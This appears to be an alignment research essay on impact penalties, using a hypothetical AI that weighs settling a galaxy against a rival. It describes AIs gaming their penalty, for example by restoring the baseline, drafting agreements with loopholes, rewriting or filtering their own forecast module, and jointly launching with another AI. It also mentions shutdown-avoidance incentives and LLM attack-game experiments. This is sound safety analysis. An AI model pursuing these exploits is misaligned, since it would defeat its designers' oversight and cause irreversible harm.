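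They illustrate the definition with two states. The default action leads irreversibly from the first state to the second, while another action keeps the world in the first. Each future task is to reach one of the two states. In the rival's case, the first state could be an untouched galaxy and the second a galaxy the rival has settled. Doing nothing lets the rival settle the galaxy, and the other action blocks the rival. As long as the AI keeps blocking, both tasks remain possible, because it can always stop later.

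The AI has a reason to block the rival whenever

F(untouched) > (1 − γ) · F(settled)

where F is the probability of each future task and γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.99, the AI interferes unless the "untouched" task is at most 1% as likely as the "settled" one. Almost any spread of future tasks therefore produces interference.

Their remedy is a reference agent that follows the default policy. Suppose the AI needs n steps to complete a future task from its current state and the reference agent needs n′. The AI gets the bonus only once both have finished, so its discounted value is γ^max(n, n′). If the AI follows the default policy, it is in the same state as the reference agent, so n equals n′ and the bonus is worth γ^n′. A different policy might make n smaller, but the AI would still have to wait for the reference agent, so it can't increase the bonus by interfering.

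Krakovna and colleagues tested this in a version of the sushi restaurant where removing the dish requires a longer route to the goal. The AI took the detour and removed the dish in every episode without the reference agent, and in none with it. When they replaced the exact calculation with a small neural network, the AI interfered an average of 0.64 times per episode without the reference agent and 0.05 times with it. This is stronger evidence than the earlier sushi result, because the AI gave up time to interfere. In the other test worlds, where nothing changes on its own, adding the reference agent did not change the side effects.

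The proof covers only deterministic worlds, so it doesn't apply to a rival with an 80% chance of launching. For the random case, Krakovna and colleagues imagine a person who walks into a room and knocks over a vase 10% of the time. The AI should leave the person alone in those cases and avoid breaking the vase itself in the other 90%. They conclude that the baseline should depend on what was going to happen this time, not on an average. This means using the same rival decision in both worlds, but Krakovna and colleagues say it is unclear how to do this outside simulations. The AI would have to know whether this rival was going to launch, and it may not find out until it is too late to respond.

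### When people want the rival stopped

Sometimes people want the AI to interfere. Suppose all the major powers have signed an agreement that forbids launches, and the rival is secretly preparing one. The AI could report it to the inspectors, which would lower the rival forecast from 0.8 to 0. Under the inaction baseline, the report incurs a penalty of 0.8, so the AI stays silent unless its task reward for reporting is larger. Under the starting-state baseline, the AI gains 0.8 by reporting the rival, but it would gain just as much by blowing up the launch site.

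Now suppose the same powers have voted to let the rival settle the systems. Stopping it would be seriously wrong, but the expected share is still 80% if the AI waits and 0% if it intervenes. A penalty calculated only from these forecasts is therefore the same in both cases, whichever baseline the designers choose and however large they make β.

A one-sided measure doesn't solve this either. If the designers keep the inaction baseline but count only increases in the number of occupied systems, the penalty is 0 whether the AI stops the rival or waits. The AI is then as free to sabotage a rival that has permission as it is to report one that breaks the agreement. The measure also implies that empty systems are better than occupied ones, which the voters in the second case would reject.

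Amodei and colleagues argue that side effects matter only as a stand-in for harm to others, so an agent needn't avoid a side effect that everyone likes. Ideally, they would have the agent understand the interests of everyone affected, but in 2016 they thought practical systems were a long way from doing this in general. In the case of a rival launch, those interests also conflict, because the rival wants to launch and the other signatories don't want it to.

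The designers could add the agreement to the description of the world and count launches that break it, but they would then have to specify what counts as a breach and how much each one matters. Lindner and colleagues think that impact measures need some notion of value, but warn that designers can get this wrong just as they can get the original reward wrong. Naiff and Goel give an example of how badly a measure can fail without one. An AI calculates that its actions will slightly shift the Earth and, over a billion years, the orbits of the planets. If impact is measured by the mass moved, killing everyone on Earth would be trivial by comparison. The occupancy measure has a similar flaw, because killing the rival's engineers changes the number of occupied systems only by preventing the launch.

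An AI might instead learn what people value, which Vika suggests it could do partly by observing how people have arranged the world. If a vase stands unbroken in the middle of a room, its owners probably want it intact. But the 100 systems are untouched because nobody has been able to reach them, so an AI could learn very little from their condition about whether people want them to stay that way.

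Deciding which ways of stopping a rival to penalise also requires value judgements. *Overcoming Clinginess in Impact Measures* proposes comparing what happens if the AI acts with what happens if it doesn't, without penalising it for the effects of other people's free decisions. This removes the AI's reason to control people, but lets it avoid a penalty by getting someone else to do the damage. An AI that wants the galaxy settled could send the rival a finished probe design and let the rival decide whether to launch. The post contrasts forcing someone at gunpoint to break a vase with doing something after which the person decides to break it. Its author came to doubt that any concise rule could separate such cases without difficult judgements about which kinds of influence are acceptable.

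Lindner and colleagues suggest that a high penalty could prompt the AI to ask its designers for feedback instead of discouraging the action directly. Preparing an interstellar launch would probably take long enough for the AI to ask. At p = 0.8 under the inaction baseline, though, a penalty threshold of 0.5 would make the AI ask before stopping the rival but not before launching its own probe. The designers may also be competing with the rival, which would give them their own reasons to approve an attack.

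## When the penalty rewards a launch after a rival has been dissuaded

Suppose the designers ask the AI to persuade the rival not to launch, and it succeeds. The rival forecast falls from 0.8 to 0, and the galaxy will stay empty unless the AI fills it. In the inaction baseline, nobody talked to the rival, so the expected share there is still 80%. The penalty is therefore 0.8 for refraining and 0.2 for launching, the same as with the outdated forecast for the bankrupt rival. Launching lowers the AI's penalty by 0.6, which gives it an incentive to launch even with no task reward for doing so.

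Updating the forecast solved the problem in that case because the rival would have gone bankrupt whatever the AI did. It doesn't help here because the AI dissuaded this rival, so an accurate forecast of the world without the AI's efforts still includes an 80% chance of a launch.

For any original forecast p, the penalty is p for refraining and 1 − p for launching, so launching lowers the penalty by 2p − 1. This is a gain whenever p was above one half, and raising β makes the gain larger. The more likely the rival was to launch, the more the AI gains by launching after dissuading it. If launching also earns the usual reward of 0.3, the AI launches whenever p was above 0.35.

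An AI that plans ahead could take on the persuasion with the launch already in mind. Suppose it earns 0.5 when the rival signs an agreement to stay home, and nothing for launching:

| Plan | Expected share | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay idle | 80% | 0 | 0 |
| Persuade the rival, then refrain | 0% | 0.8 | −0.3 |
| Persuade the rival, then launch | 100% | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Persuade the rival, then talk it back into launching | 80% | 0 | 0.5 |

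The plan the designers intended scores worst. Persuading the rival to launch after all scores best because it restores the baseline exactly. Once the rival has scrapped its equipment, that is no longer possible, and launching is the best remaining plan. With the usual launch reward, launching is the best plan even while the rival can still be persuaded, with a score of 0.6.

Arbital's *Low impact*, an entry in an online reference work that covers AI alignment, describes the closest published case. People use a low-impact AI to stop another AI from turning the galaxies into paperclips. Stopping it changes the future of many galaxies, so the low-impact AI might try to restore the earlier probability of paperclips, or carry out the plan in a way that probably fails. The persuading AI could similarly draft an agreement with a loophole, so that it receives its 0.5 for the signature but the rival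 remains as likely to launch as before.

Krakovna and colleagues suggest comparing with what would have happened in the particular case instead of with an average, but this doesn't remove the incentive to launch. If the rival was going to launch, the penalty is 1 for refraining and 0 for launching, and if it wasn't, the penalties are reversed. An AI that can't tell which case it is in faces the same average penalties, 0.8 for refraining and 0.2 for launching. An AI that has seen the rival's launch orders knows the rival would have launched without its persuasion, so launching reduces its penalty by the full 1.

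### Which penalties remove the reward

The incentive depends on combining the inaction baseline with a measure that counts changes in both directions. These are the total penalties for the two plans under other combinations:

| Baseline | What counts | Persuade, then refrain | Persuade, then launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inaction | All changes | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Inaction | Newly occupied systems only | 0 | 0.2 |
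| Stepwise with rollouts | All changes | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| Stepwise with rollouts | Newly occupied systems only | 0 | 1 |
| Starting state | All changes | 0 | 1 |

Under the stepwise baseline with rollouts, the AI receives a one-time penalty of 0.8 for persuading the rival. From then on, the comparison starts from a world in which the rival has given up, so launching adds a penalty of 1. This further penalty is that large only if the rival stays persuaded without further effort. If the rival would return to its old plans as soon as the AI stopped talking to it, the rollout without a launch ends at 80% again, and the penalty for launching is only 0.2.

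Counting only newly occupied systems also removes the reward but not the discount. An AI that earns 0.3 for launching still has a net gain of 0.1 under the inaction baseline.

Attainable utility has the same threshold of one half. If values are compared after the rival has had its chance to launch, the goals of holding the systems and of keeping them untouched each have a value of 0.2 in the inaction baseline. Once the AI has dissuaded the rival, both goals are fully attainable for as long as the AI leaves the systems alone, so the average change is 0.8. Launching makes the values 1 and 0, for an average change of 0.5. Launching therefore lowers the penalty by 0.3, or by p − 0.5 in general. In the earlier case, this absolute measure blocked the launch because it counted the AI's gain in power. Here the AI has already gained that power by dissuading the rival, and launching reduces the deviation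 from the baseline because it destroys the option of an untouched galaxy. The losses-only version gives a penalty of 0 for refraining and 0.1 for launching.

### The vase on the conveyor belt

Agents in simulated worlds have shown this behaviour. In Krakovna and colleagues' Vase environment, a vase rides along a conveyor belt and breaks if it reaches the end. The agent earns 50 points for taking the vase off the belt, and each episode lasts 20 steps. The designers want the agent to take the vase off the belt and then stay put. An agent without an impact penalty did that almost every time, with a scaled score of 0.98.

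With the inaction baseline, several agents took the vase off, collected the reward and put it back on the belt to break, like the robot with the vase on the shelf. The outcome depended on whether the measure counted gains and on whether it discounted states that take longer to reach:

| Measure, with the inaction baseline | Time discount | No time discount |
|---|---|---|
| Unreachability | Put the vase back | Left it off |
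| Relative reachability, losses only | Put the vase back | Left it off |
| Relative reachability, all changes | Put the vase back | Put the vase back |
| Attainable utility, losses only | Sometimes put it back | Not tested |
| Attainable utility, all changes | Put the vase back | Not tested |

The two measures under which the agent left the vase alone count saving it as no loss, because the agent could still break it later. With no penalty, the agent has nothing to offset. With a time discount, saving the vase counts as a small loss, because a broken vase is now some steps away instead of already there. Krakovna and colleagues attribute the mixed result for attainable utility to the learning algorithm, which probably hadn't converged. Every measure passed with both the starting-state and stepwise baselines.

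Turner and colleagues ran a similar test on seven agents. Only the two with an inaction baseline put the vase back. One used attainable utility and the other used relative reachability with a time discount, so the results match the table.

The agent loses no reward by moving in the Vase environment, so even a very small penalty can make it worthwhile to put the vase back. This helps to explain why the failing agents still failed with the best of eight values of β. An interstellar launch takes a lot of effort, and the AI would go ahead only if that effort reduced its reward by less than 0.6. Unlike the vase, a rival can also react, and it might abandon the agreement if it sees the AI preparing to launch.

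### Restoring a harm and replacing it

The vase agent puts the vase back on the belt that was going to break it, whereas the AI that launches after dissuading its rival fills the galaxy itself. Impact researchers would call both offsetting, since both bring the world closer to the baseline. *Offsetting Harm* (Deigan 2021) makes a moral distinction between such cases.

In Deigan's example, B's machine is about to give C a painful shock, and the more weight there is on the machine's scale, the more it will hurt. A bystander, A, puts a one-pound weight on the scale and takes a different one-pound weight off. Deigan thinks this is permissible, although the shock is worse than if A had only taken the weight off. In another version, A stops B from shocking C and then gives C a shock of the same strength. C ends up exactly as badly off as if A had stayed away, but what A does seems clearly wrong.

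Deigan explains the difference by where the harm comes from. When A swaps weights, a shock is coming whatever A does, so A's total contribution to it is zero. But when A replaces B's shock, the whole harm comes from A. He therefore suggests a rule against making a net positive contribution to any harm. Launching after a rival has been dissuaded is a case of replacement. The rival is no longer going to launch, so if settling the galaxy is a harm, the AI contributes all of it.

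Deigan assumes that doing harm is worse than allowing it, though he has doubts about this himself. People who judge actions only by their results needn't accept his rule, but they have no reason to approve of the launch either, because the galaxy can now stay empty, which is what the people who sent the AI to negotiate wanted.

### Recalling a probe sent by mistake

Designers want some offsetting. Suppose there is no rival and the AI mistakenly sends a slow probe that a radio signal can still recall. Under the inaction baseline, recalling the probe lowers the penalty from 1 to 0. Under the stepwise baseline with rollouts, recalling it incurs a penalty of 1, for the same reason that cancelling a running countdown does.

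Krakovna and colleagues, in their paper on future tasks, separate the two kinds of offsetting by whether the effect being offset is part of the task. A robot that goes shopping should close the front door behind it, because an open door is not part of the task. If its task is to rescue a vase, it should not break the vase afterward, because the purpose was to keep the vase intact. By the same test, the AI should recall the mistaken probe and leave the galaxy empty after persuading the rival.

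The inaction baseline encourages both kinds, but it can even discourage the wanted kind. Suppose the AI has dissuaded the rival and then sends the probe by mistake. Letting the probe fly incurs a penalty of 0.2, while recalling it leaves the galaxy empty and incurs a penalty of 0.8, so the AI's penalty is 0.6 lower if it doesn't correct its mistake.

Lindner and colleagues trace unwanted offsetting to the way designers write rewards. Designers usually reward a sign that the task is complete, such as the vase being off the belt or the rival's signature on an agreement. They don't separately reward the consequences that made the task worth doing, because nobody can list them all. The penalty still applies to those consequences, so the agent gains by reversing them.

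A probe near light speed can't be recalled, so offsetting its launch has to mean something other than undoing it. Deigan points out that offsetting often works this way. Someone who pays to remove carbon dioxide from the air doesn't remove the molecules her own car emitted. An AI whose fast probe is going to occupy 10 systems by mistake could persuade another actor to give up 10 systems that the other actor was about to settle. The number of occupied systems would then match the baseline, and the AI's penalty would be 0.

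Whether saving 10 star systems makes up for losing 10 others depends on whether star systems are interchangeable. Carbon dioxide plausibly does its damage through its total concentration in the atmosphere, so it doesn't matter which molecules somebody removes. But if one of the lost systems had life and none of the saved ones do, the AI has prevented one harm and caused a different one, which Deigan's rule doesn't allow.

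Naiff and Goel warn that the inaction baseline calls for reversing an effect no matter how much harm that does, and that undoing something long afterwards can hurt people who have since built on it. If the AI's probes settled 10 systems a thousand years ago and people now live there, emptying those systems would bring the count back to the baseline.

As a compromise, Naiff and Goel consider an agent that chooses a whole plan for a limited period and compares it with doing nothing from the start of that period. The agent has a reason to offset effects that arise within the period, but not older ones. With a ten-year period, the AI would gain by recalling a mistaken probe in year three, and it would have no reason to empty settled systems a thousand years later. But if it dissuaded the rival in year one, it would also gain by launching in year three. A time limit can't allow one kind of offsetting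 and prevent the other when both take about equally long.

A baseline that designers never update is a problem in other research too. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) compares how people act with an AI's advice to how they would act without it. It holds the unaided behaviour fixed, although people's unaided competence fades when they stop practising. The paper leaves a baseline that changes over time to future work.

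### A lasting reward for the untouched galaxy

Vika proposes a lasting task reward, which the agent would earn in every state where the vase is intact, not just once for moving it. She concedes that designers can't list everything an agent should not do. But she thinks it reasonable to expect them to say which results belong to the task, since that is part of saying what the agent should do.

In the case where the rival has been dissuaded, the designers would add a reward w that the AI receives if the galaxy ends up untouched. Refraining then scores w − 0.8 and launching scores −0.2, so the AI refrains if w is above 0.6. If launching also earns a reward of 0.3, w has to be above 0.9.

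The designers have to choose carefully which state to reward. If they reward the AI for as long as the rival launches no probes, the AI can launch its own, keep the reward and still lower its penalty by 0.6. Similarly, a robot that earned points for every second the vase was off the belt could smash the vase on the floor and keep earning points.

The AI could also persuade the rival to launch after all. The penalty would then be 0, and the galaxy would stay empty with probability 0.2, for a total of 0.2w. Refraining is better than this only if w is above 1.

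A reward this large may also outweigh the penalty for other harm, which is the first objection from Lindner and colleagues. Suppose w is 1.1 and nobody has talked to the rival yet. Waiting scores 0.2 × 1.1 = 0.22. Stopping the rival scores 1.1 − 0.8 = 0.3, and the occupancy measure gives the same penalty of 0.8 for persuasion and for sabotage. Raising w above 1 therefore replaces the AI's incentive to undo its work with an incentive to stop the rival in whatever way is easiest. The designers could forbid sabotage separately, but impact penalties were supposed to make listing forbidden acts unnecessary.

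Keeping a rival dissuaded may also be one of the tasks they mention that have no clear end state. If the AI receives a reward for every successful round of talks, the designers can't identify a single moment when the task is complete and should stay complete.

Their third objection, the incentive to avoid shutdown, applies if the AI receives a small reward for every year the galaxy stays empty, because shutdown would end those rewards. A single reward for the final outcome would weaken this incentive, provided the AI cares about the outcome whether or not it is still running. But the AI would still have a reason to avoid shutdown if it expected the rival to resume its plans afterward.

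### Restarting the baseline after each reward

Vika's other proposal is to restart the inaction baseline at each task reward, which she intends for cases where designers can't write a lasting reward. After each restart, the penalty compares the actual world with how the world would have developed from that moment if the agent had done nothing. Using a fixed snapshot of the world at the moment of the reward instead would bring back interference.

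Suppose the AI receives its reward when the rival signs. The new baseline starts after the rival has given up, so its expected share is 0%. Refraining now adds no further penalty, while launching adds a penalty of 1. In the Vase environment, the baseline would restart as soon as the vase left the belt, and the agent would have no reason to put it back.

A delay between the work and the reward makes the penalty favor a launch again. Vika notes that the agent still needs inaction rollouts at each restart, because delayed effects would otherwise escape the penalty. Suppose the rival gives up in March and the AI gets its reward in December, after inspectors confirm that the rival's site is empty. At the December restart, the designers compare the forecast for the actual world with the old baseline of 80%. If the AI has done nothing since March, the penalty is 0.8. If it launched in November,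 the penalty is 0.2, and its probes are part of the new baseline. The AI therefore gets a lower penalty if it launches before the inspectors report.

The restart also fails if the rival needs constant persuading. In the new baseline the AI does nothing, so the talks stop and the rival again launches with probability 0.8. An AI that keeps the talks going holds the share at 0% and incurs a penalty of 0.8, while launching incurs a penalty of only 0.2, so the penalty again favors launching.

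Vika assumes that task rewards are rare and that designers don't add small rewards for progress. If the AI received a reward after every meeting, the baseline would restart each time. A probe sent by mistake between two meetings would soon become part of the baseline, and the AI would lose its reason to recall it.

### Separating the effects of the task by cause

Lindner and colleagues conclude that offsetting needs a new kind of baseline, and they sketch one based on causal graphs, which are diagrams with arrows running from causes to effects. The designers mark the goal of the task and follow the arrows leading out of it to find the task's consequences. The agent must not offset these consequences, but it may offset anything else it has changed.

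In the rival's case, the goal is for the rival to agree to stay home. An arrow leads from that agreement to the rival's probes staying on the ground, and another leads from there to the systems staying empty. The AI may not disturb either result, so it may not launch. A probe sent by mistake doesn't follow from the agreement, so the AI may recall it. This rule gives the right answer in both cases, regardless of p or the size of the reward.

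The designers have to include the goal's indirect effects, though. Lindner and colleagues speak of the goal's causal "children", which normally means its direct effects. The systems staying empty is an indirect effect, which follows from the rival's probes staying on the ground. If the rule protected only the children, the AI would have to leave the rival's probes on the ground but could fill the systems with its own.

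Following every arrow protects bad consequences along with good ones. Suppose the rival keeps its word but sells its finished probes to someone who plans to use them. The sale is a consequence of the agreement, so the AI is not allowed to work against it. Arbital raises a similar objection to exempting everything that follows from a completed task. An AI that has to paint all cars pink might use paint made of self-replicating machines, and their later spread would then be exempt.

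Arbital considers protecting only the consequences that most ways of doing the task would have. Most ways of painting a car pink lead its owner to notice the colour, but few lead to replicating machines. Similarly, most ways of dissuading a rival leave the galaxy empty, but few put the rival's probes on the market. However, people don't always want the typical consequences. If most ways of shutting down a nuclear plant released some radioactivity, people would still want the AI to prevent the release.

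The causal proposal also needs a graph that includes the rival's reasons for not launching and what the rival will do with its equipment. Lindner and colleagues suggested the proposal in 2021 as a research direction, without testing it experimentally, and only for tasks with a definite goal state. They left tasks that give rewards gradually, as long negotiations might, as an open problem.

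## When several penalised AIs expect each other to launch

An AI can misjudge p, the probability that its rival launches, even if the rival isn't bluffing. If it believes p is 0.8 when the true probability is 0.2, it launches at a penalty of 0.2 under the inaction baseline. With the correct forecast, the penalty would have been 0.8 and the total −0.5.

The AI loses less from the opposite mistake. If it puts the chance of a rival launch at 0.2 when the true chance is 0.8, it stays idle and misses an expected gain of 0.1. Launching scores 0.3 if the rival was going to launch anyway and −0.7 if not. The AI therefore launches when 0.3p is greater than 0.7(1 − p), which again gives the threshold of 0.7. In effect, it treats a needless launch as a little over twice as bad as a missed one.

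The penalty doesn't count losing the race, so the AI's designers might weigh the two mistakes very differently. *"First in, last out" solution to the Fermi Paradox* (Berezin, 2018) speculates that nobody has seen aliens because the first life to reach the stars destroys all its competitors, probably without noticing them. People who believe this, and think losing the race is ten times as bad as a needless launch, would want to launch at any p above 1/11, or about 9%. People who think a needless launch is 99 times as bad as losing the race would wait until p passed 99%.

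Since a launch may be irreversible, the AI can also gain by waiting to learn what the rival will do. Suppose p is 0.8 and the AI has a chance r of learning the rival's decision early enough to launch first. If it learns that the rival will launch, it can launch with a penalty of 0 and score 0.3. Otherwise it stays idle and scores 0. Waiting therefore has an expected score of 0.8 × 0.3 × r = 0.24r, which is more than the 0.1 from launching immediately if r is above about 0.42.

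Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, describe a decision that depended on a forecast about a rival. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that uranium fission could produce an enormously powerful explosion, and he vowed to tell nobody. When war broke out, he thought Germany was probably working on a bomb, so he told colleagues and set off Britain's bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat, but he couldn't take back what he had revealed.

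The AI may also have rivals that it hasn't detected. In the penalty calculation, they can only raise p and so reduce the penalty for a launch. *First Attack, Final Offensive* (Dam, 2026) studies a different decision, whether to attack a neighbour first, and finds that undetected actors, which might help or attack an agent depending on what it does, weaken the case for going first. In one example, the neighbour is a known aggressor, and an agent that strikes first can expect to survive for 2.63 of three steps, compared with 1.91 if it does nothing. Striking is guaranteed to remain the better choice only if the chance that an undetected actor intervenes is at most 0.445. With a horizon of two hundred further steps, that limit falls to 0.039.

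Above the limit, striking is still the best choice under some beliefs about the undetected actors, but not under others. Dam's result therefore doesn't show that going first is usually a mistake. It does show that the penalty leaves out the possibility that undetected rivals will react to the AI's launch as well as launch probes themselves.

### Who computes the forecast

Armstrong and Levinstein warn that the AI calculates the penalty using its own probability estimates. If the AI earns a reward for launching, it benefits from a high estimate of the chance that its rivals will launch, because that lowers the penalty.

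Whether the AI can gain by tampering with the forecast depends on how its designers define the penalty. Suppose the AI's honest forecast is 0.2, but it could rewrite its forecasting module to output 1. Before deciding, it would score its options like this:

| Forecast used in the penalty | Refrain | Launch | Tamper, then launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI's forecast when it makes the plan | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
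| Whatever the module outputs at launch | 0 | −0.5 | 0.3 |

In the first row, the AI judges the whole plan by what it believes now, so it gains nothing by tampering. Armstrong and Levinstein similarly argue that an AI committed to low impact will make sure its future versions are too, but they don't find this fully reassuring. They want designers to define the estimates abstractly instead of as "the output of that box over there", because the AI could physically change the box. They also worry about how data is processed before it reaches the module. An AI that filtered out reports of the rival's budget cuts would get a higher forecast without touching the module.

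Training could produce the same bias even if the AI never plans to cheat. If the training reward uses the AI's own forecasts, versions that overestimate p get higher scores for launching, and training reinforces them.

Designers could make the AI record its forecast before it considers a launch. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, used this order in simulated nuclear crises, where each language model had to predict its opponent's next move and state its confidence before choosing its own move, then explain any mismatch between its prediction and its choice. An AI that knows what the forecast is for could still exaggerate it, so designers might test its accuracy on smaller events, such as the date of the rival's next engine test. They could also get the forecast from someone who doesn't want the launch to go ahead.

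### Two AIs with the same penalty

An honest forecast is still hard to make when the rival is another penalised AI, because each AI's decision depends on what it expects the other to do. Suppose AIs A and B have the same inaction baseline, a β of 1 and a reward of 0.3 for launching, whichever probes arrive first. There are no other rivals, and the AIs decide at the same time without seeing each other's choice. Their totals are:

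| | B refrains | B launches |
|---|---|---|
| A refrains | A: 0, B: 0 | A: 0, B: −0.7 |
| A launches | A: −0.7, B: 0 | A: 0.3, B: 0.3 |

Each AI launches if it thinks the other is more than 70% likely to launch. There are two stable outcomes, in which neither AI could do better by changing only its own choice. Both refrain if they expect restraint, and both launch if they expect a launch. When both launch, their forecasts are correct and each incurs a penalty of 0, because the other would have filled the galaxy anyway, even though all 100 systems would have stayed empty if neither had launched.

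Game theorists call this situation a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag only by working together, although each could catch a hare alone. Launching together corresponds to catching the stag, because it gives both AIs their highest score, and refraining corresponds to catching a hare, because it scores 0 whatever the other AI does. An AI that knows nothing about the other and gives it a 50% chance of launching will refrain. If the reward is 0.6, the threshold falls to 40% and the same AI launches.

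Dam cites two papers on a similar problem between civilisations. Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis (2018) apply a Cold War game to first contact and warn that without communication, both sides could fall into a "Hobbesian trap", where each attacks because it fears being attacked. Jebari and Asker (2024) reply that the two sides would avoid the trap if each thought the other unlikely to attack. The expectations of two penalised AIs can be self-fulfilling in the same way. But unlike the two sides in a Hobbesian trap, who would both prefer peace, the AIs both score higher if they launch.

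In a larger group, each AI launches at a lower estimated chance that any particular rival will launch. If the rivals decide independently, the threshold is 45% per rival when there are two rivals, 26% when there are four and 11% when there are ten.

### Announcements, inspections and visible restraint

The AIs could settle on restraint by announcing it, and each would have good reason to believe the other. An AI that secretly planned to launch would want the other to launch too, because it scores 0.3 if both launch and −0.7 if it launches alone, so it would gain nothing by falsely announcing restraint.

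But an announced launch is just as believable, and both AIs score higher if they agree to launch. Designers who want an empty galaxy therefore can't simply let the AIs negotiate. They would have to limit what the AIs can agree to, or give each AI evidence that the other is holding back.

Inspections could provide that evidence. Suppose A thinks there is an 80% chance that B is preparing a launch, and an inspection would detect real preparations half the time. If the inspectors find nothing, A's forecast drops to 0.4/0.6, or about 67%, which is just low enough to make A refrain. A second inspection that finds nothing lowers it to 50%. But if the inspectors find preparations, the forecast rises to 100% and A launches too, so inspections help when both AIs are holding back and only need to show it.

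Restraint becomes easier if one AI publicly decides first. If A permanently dismantles its launch site, B would incur the full penalty of 1 for launching, so it refrains. If A launches instead, B can follow without a penalty. B would therefore have done nothing if A had done nothing, so the baseline for A's decision is an empty galaxy, and launching scores −0.7.

A and B therefore each do best by refraining. This works only if A's forecast includes how B would react and A's restraint is permanent. If A could secretly rebuild its launch site, B would again have to guess whether A would launch.

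### Large effects from low-impact AIs

Armstrong and Levinstein warn that a series of AIs could together have a large impact even if none does individually. The double launch is an extreme case because the two penalties total 0 even though the AIs together change the outcome for all 100 systems.

*Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment* (Rustagi and Saisubramanian, 2024) studies robots that are harmless alone but cause problems together. For example, several warehouse robots carrying large shelves can block a narrow corridor that people need to use. Methods that consider each robot separately miss this. The two launches are the opposite case, since each would incur the full penalty alone and escapes it only because of the other.

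Their solution uses a central monitor that calculates a penalty for the joint effect and divides it according to how much each robot could have reduced that effect. If both AIs launch, the formula gives each a penalty of 0.5, which is more than the reward of 0.3. But if only B launches, A still receives a third of the penalty despite doing nothing. An AI that is certain the other will launch therefore scores −0.2 for launching too and −0.33 for staying idle, so both launching is still a stable outcome. The method also ranks completing tasks above avoiding side effects, so it would do little to stop an AI whose task was to launch.

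Armstrong and Levinstein suggest making each AI indifferent to the existence and outputs of the others, so that it calculates its penalty as if they were switched off. This would prevent the double launch, because A would ignore B's launch, compute a penalty of 1 for its own and refrain, whatever it expected B to do. But the baseline would still include rivals run by people.

Armstrong and Levinstein call this a patch for one particular issue, and one of their examples shows how indifference can allow a large joint effect. People want to deflect an asteroid with a laser, so they ask one AI, Alice, for the x-coordinate and another, Bob, for the y-coordinate. Each cares only about worlds where the other is switched off. In those worlds the laser misses because it lacks the other coordinate, so supplying one has almost no impact. Both AIs give the right coordinate, and the laser deflects the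 asteroid. People want the joint effect in this example, but two AIs could divide an interstellar launch in the same way, with one building the probes and the other the launcher.

The method also breaks down if the AIs can see each other. Each would have to act as if the other were off while seeing that it was on, and Armstrong and Levinstein expect the AIs' behaviour to become undefined. The researchers hope an AI could learn a general rule, such as the one against self-replicating probes, from worlds where the other AI is off, and keep to it when the other is on. But the rule "launch only if the other AI is on" would also have a low impact in all of those worlds, and Armstrong and Levinstein know of no easy way to exclude artificial rules like this.

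### The unilateralist's curse

Bostrom and colleagues describe another way for a group to launch too often, which they call the unilateralist's curse. Several actors could each start a project that would affect everyone. They all want what is best for everyone, but they estimate the project's value separately, and each goes ahead if its own estimate is positive. The most optimistic actor then decides for all of them. If the true value is V and N actors make independent errors, the chance that somebody goes ahead is

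1 − F(−V)ᴺ

where F(x) is the probability that an error is at most x. Suppose V is −1, so the project is harmful, and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. A single actor goes ahead 16% of the time, but in a group of five there is a 58% chance that at least one does.

The unilateralist's curse requires only one actor to misjudge the project's value. The double launch requires two AIs, because an AI that knows it is launching alone incurs the full penalty, but it can happen even when both have perfect information. Better information would therefore prevent the curse but not necessarily the double launch.

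Bostrom and colleagues say that a rational actor should value the project as if its own decision were decisive, meaning that everyone else has decided against it. In their model, this makes actors much more cautious. With four actors, each should go ahead only if it estimates the project's value at above 1, although the project is worth doing whenever its true value is above 0.

For a launch, the same assumption means that no rival is going to launch, so the penalty is 1 and the AI refrains. The inaction baseline seems to follow similar reasoning, because 1 − p is the probability that the AI's launch is decisive. But it reduces only the penalty by that probability, and the AI still gets its full reward when the launch makes no difference. If the reward also counted only in decisive cases, the total would be

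(1 − p)(0.3 − 1) = −0.7(1 − p)

This is negative for every p below 1, so the AI would never launch if there was any chance the galaxy would otherwise stay empty. The question doesn't come up in Bostrom and colleagues' model, where a project has the same value whoever carries it out and nobody earns a private reward.

The curse can also trigger the double launch. Suppose ten penalised AIs are watching one company that has a 50% chance of launching. Each estimates this chance with an independent, normally distributed error that has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. At first, each AI considers only the company and would launch if its estimate was above 70%. But then it realises that one of the other nine might overestimate the company's chances and launch, which is a further reason to expect the galaxy to fill up. The others reason in the same way:

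| Round of reasoning | Estimate needed to launch | Chance that a given AI launches | Chance that any of nine others launches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 2% | 19% |
| 2 | 63% | 10% | 59% |
| 3 | 26% | 99% | Almost 100% |

By the third round, nearly all the AIs launch, including those that estimated the company's chances correctly. If they shared their estimates at the start and used the average, the error would shrink to about 3 percentage points and the average would almost never reach 70%.

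The remedies that Bostrom and colleagues propose for the curse include sharing information and holding a majority vote among the actors able to go ahead. A vote would backfire with the two penalised AIs, which would both vote to launch because they score higher if they launch together. Bostrom and colleagues mention that the vote could include everyone the project affects, which would matter a great deal for a launch.

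Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, thinks that negotiations and institutions often limit the curse. A single city could probably afford to start cooling the planet with sulphate aerosols, but it seems unlikely to do so if the rest of the world objects. He expects the curse to matter most for rare disasters, poorly regulated areas and new technologies, and he thinks future AI fits all three. An AI's interstellar launch would be a clear example.

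### Experiments on moving first

No published experiment appears to have tested agents with impact penalties that expect each other to move first. The closest is by Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, who had language models choose repeatedly between attacking and doing nothing. The prompt ranked attacking alone as the best outcome, followed by mutual restraint, mutual attack and, worst of all, doing nothing while the other side attacks. The agents chose at the same time, and the first attack ended the game. Four models, including GPT-5, played 20 games each in every condition:

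| Condition | Games that ended in an attack |
|---|---|
| Two agents, unknown length | 65% |
| Three agents, unknown length | 81.3% |
| Two agents, told the game lasts ten periods | 100% |
| Two agents, non-binding messages | 42.5% |

In the first condition, 51 of the 52 attacks came in the first period, before the agents had seen the other side do anything. The models differed greatly. Anthropic's Sonnet never attacked in that condition, while GPT-5 argued in one game that attacking guaranteed it would avoid the worst payoff. Chupilkin cautions that this written reasoning does not directly show how a model decides.

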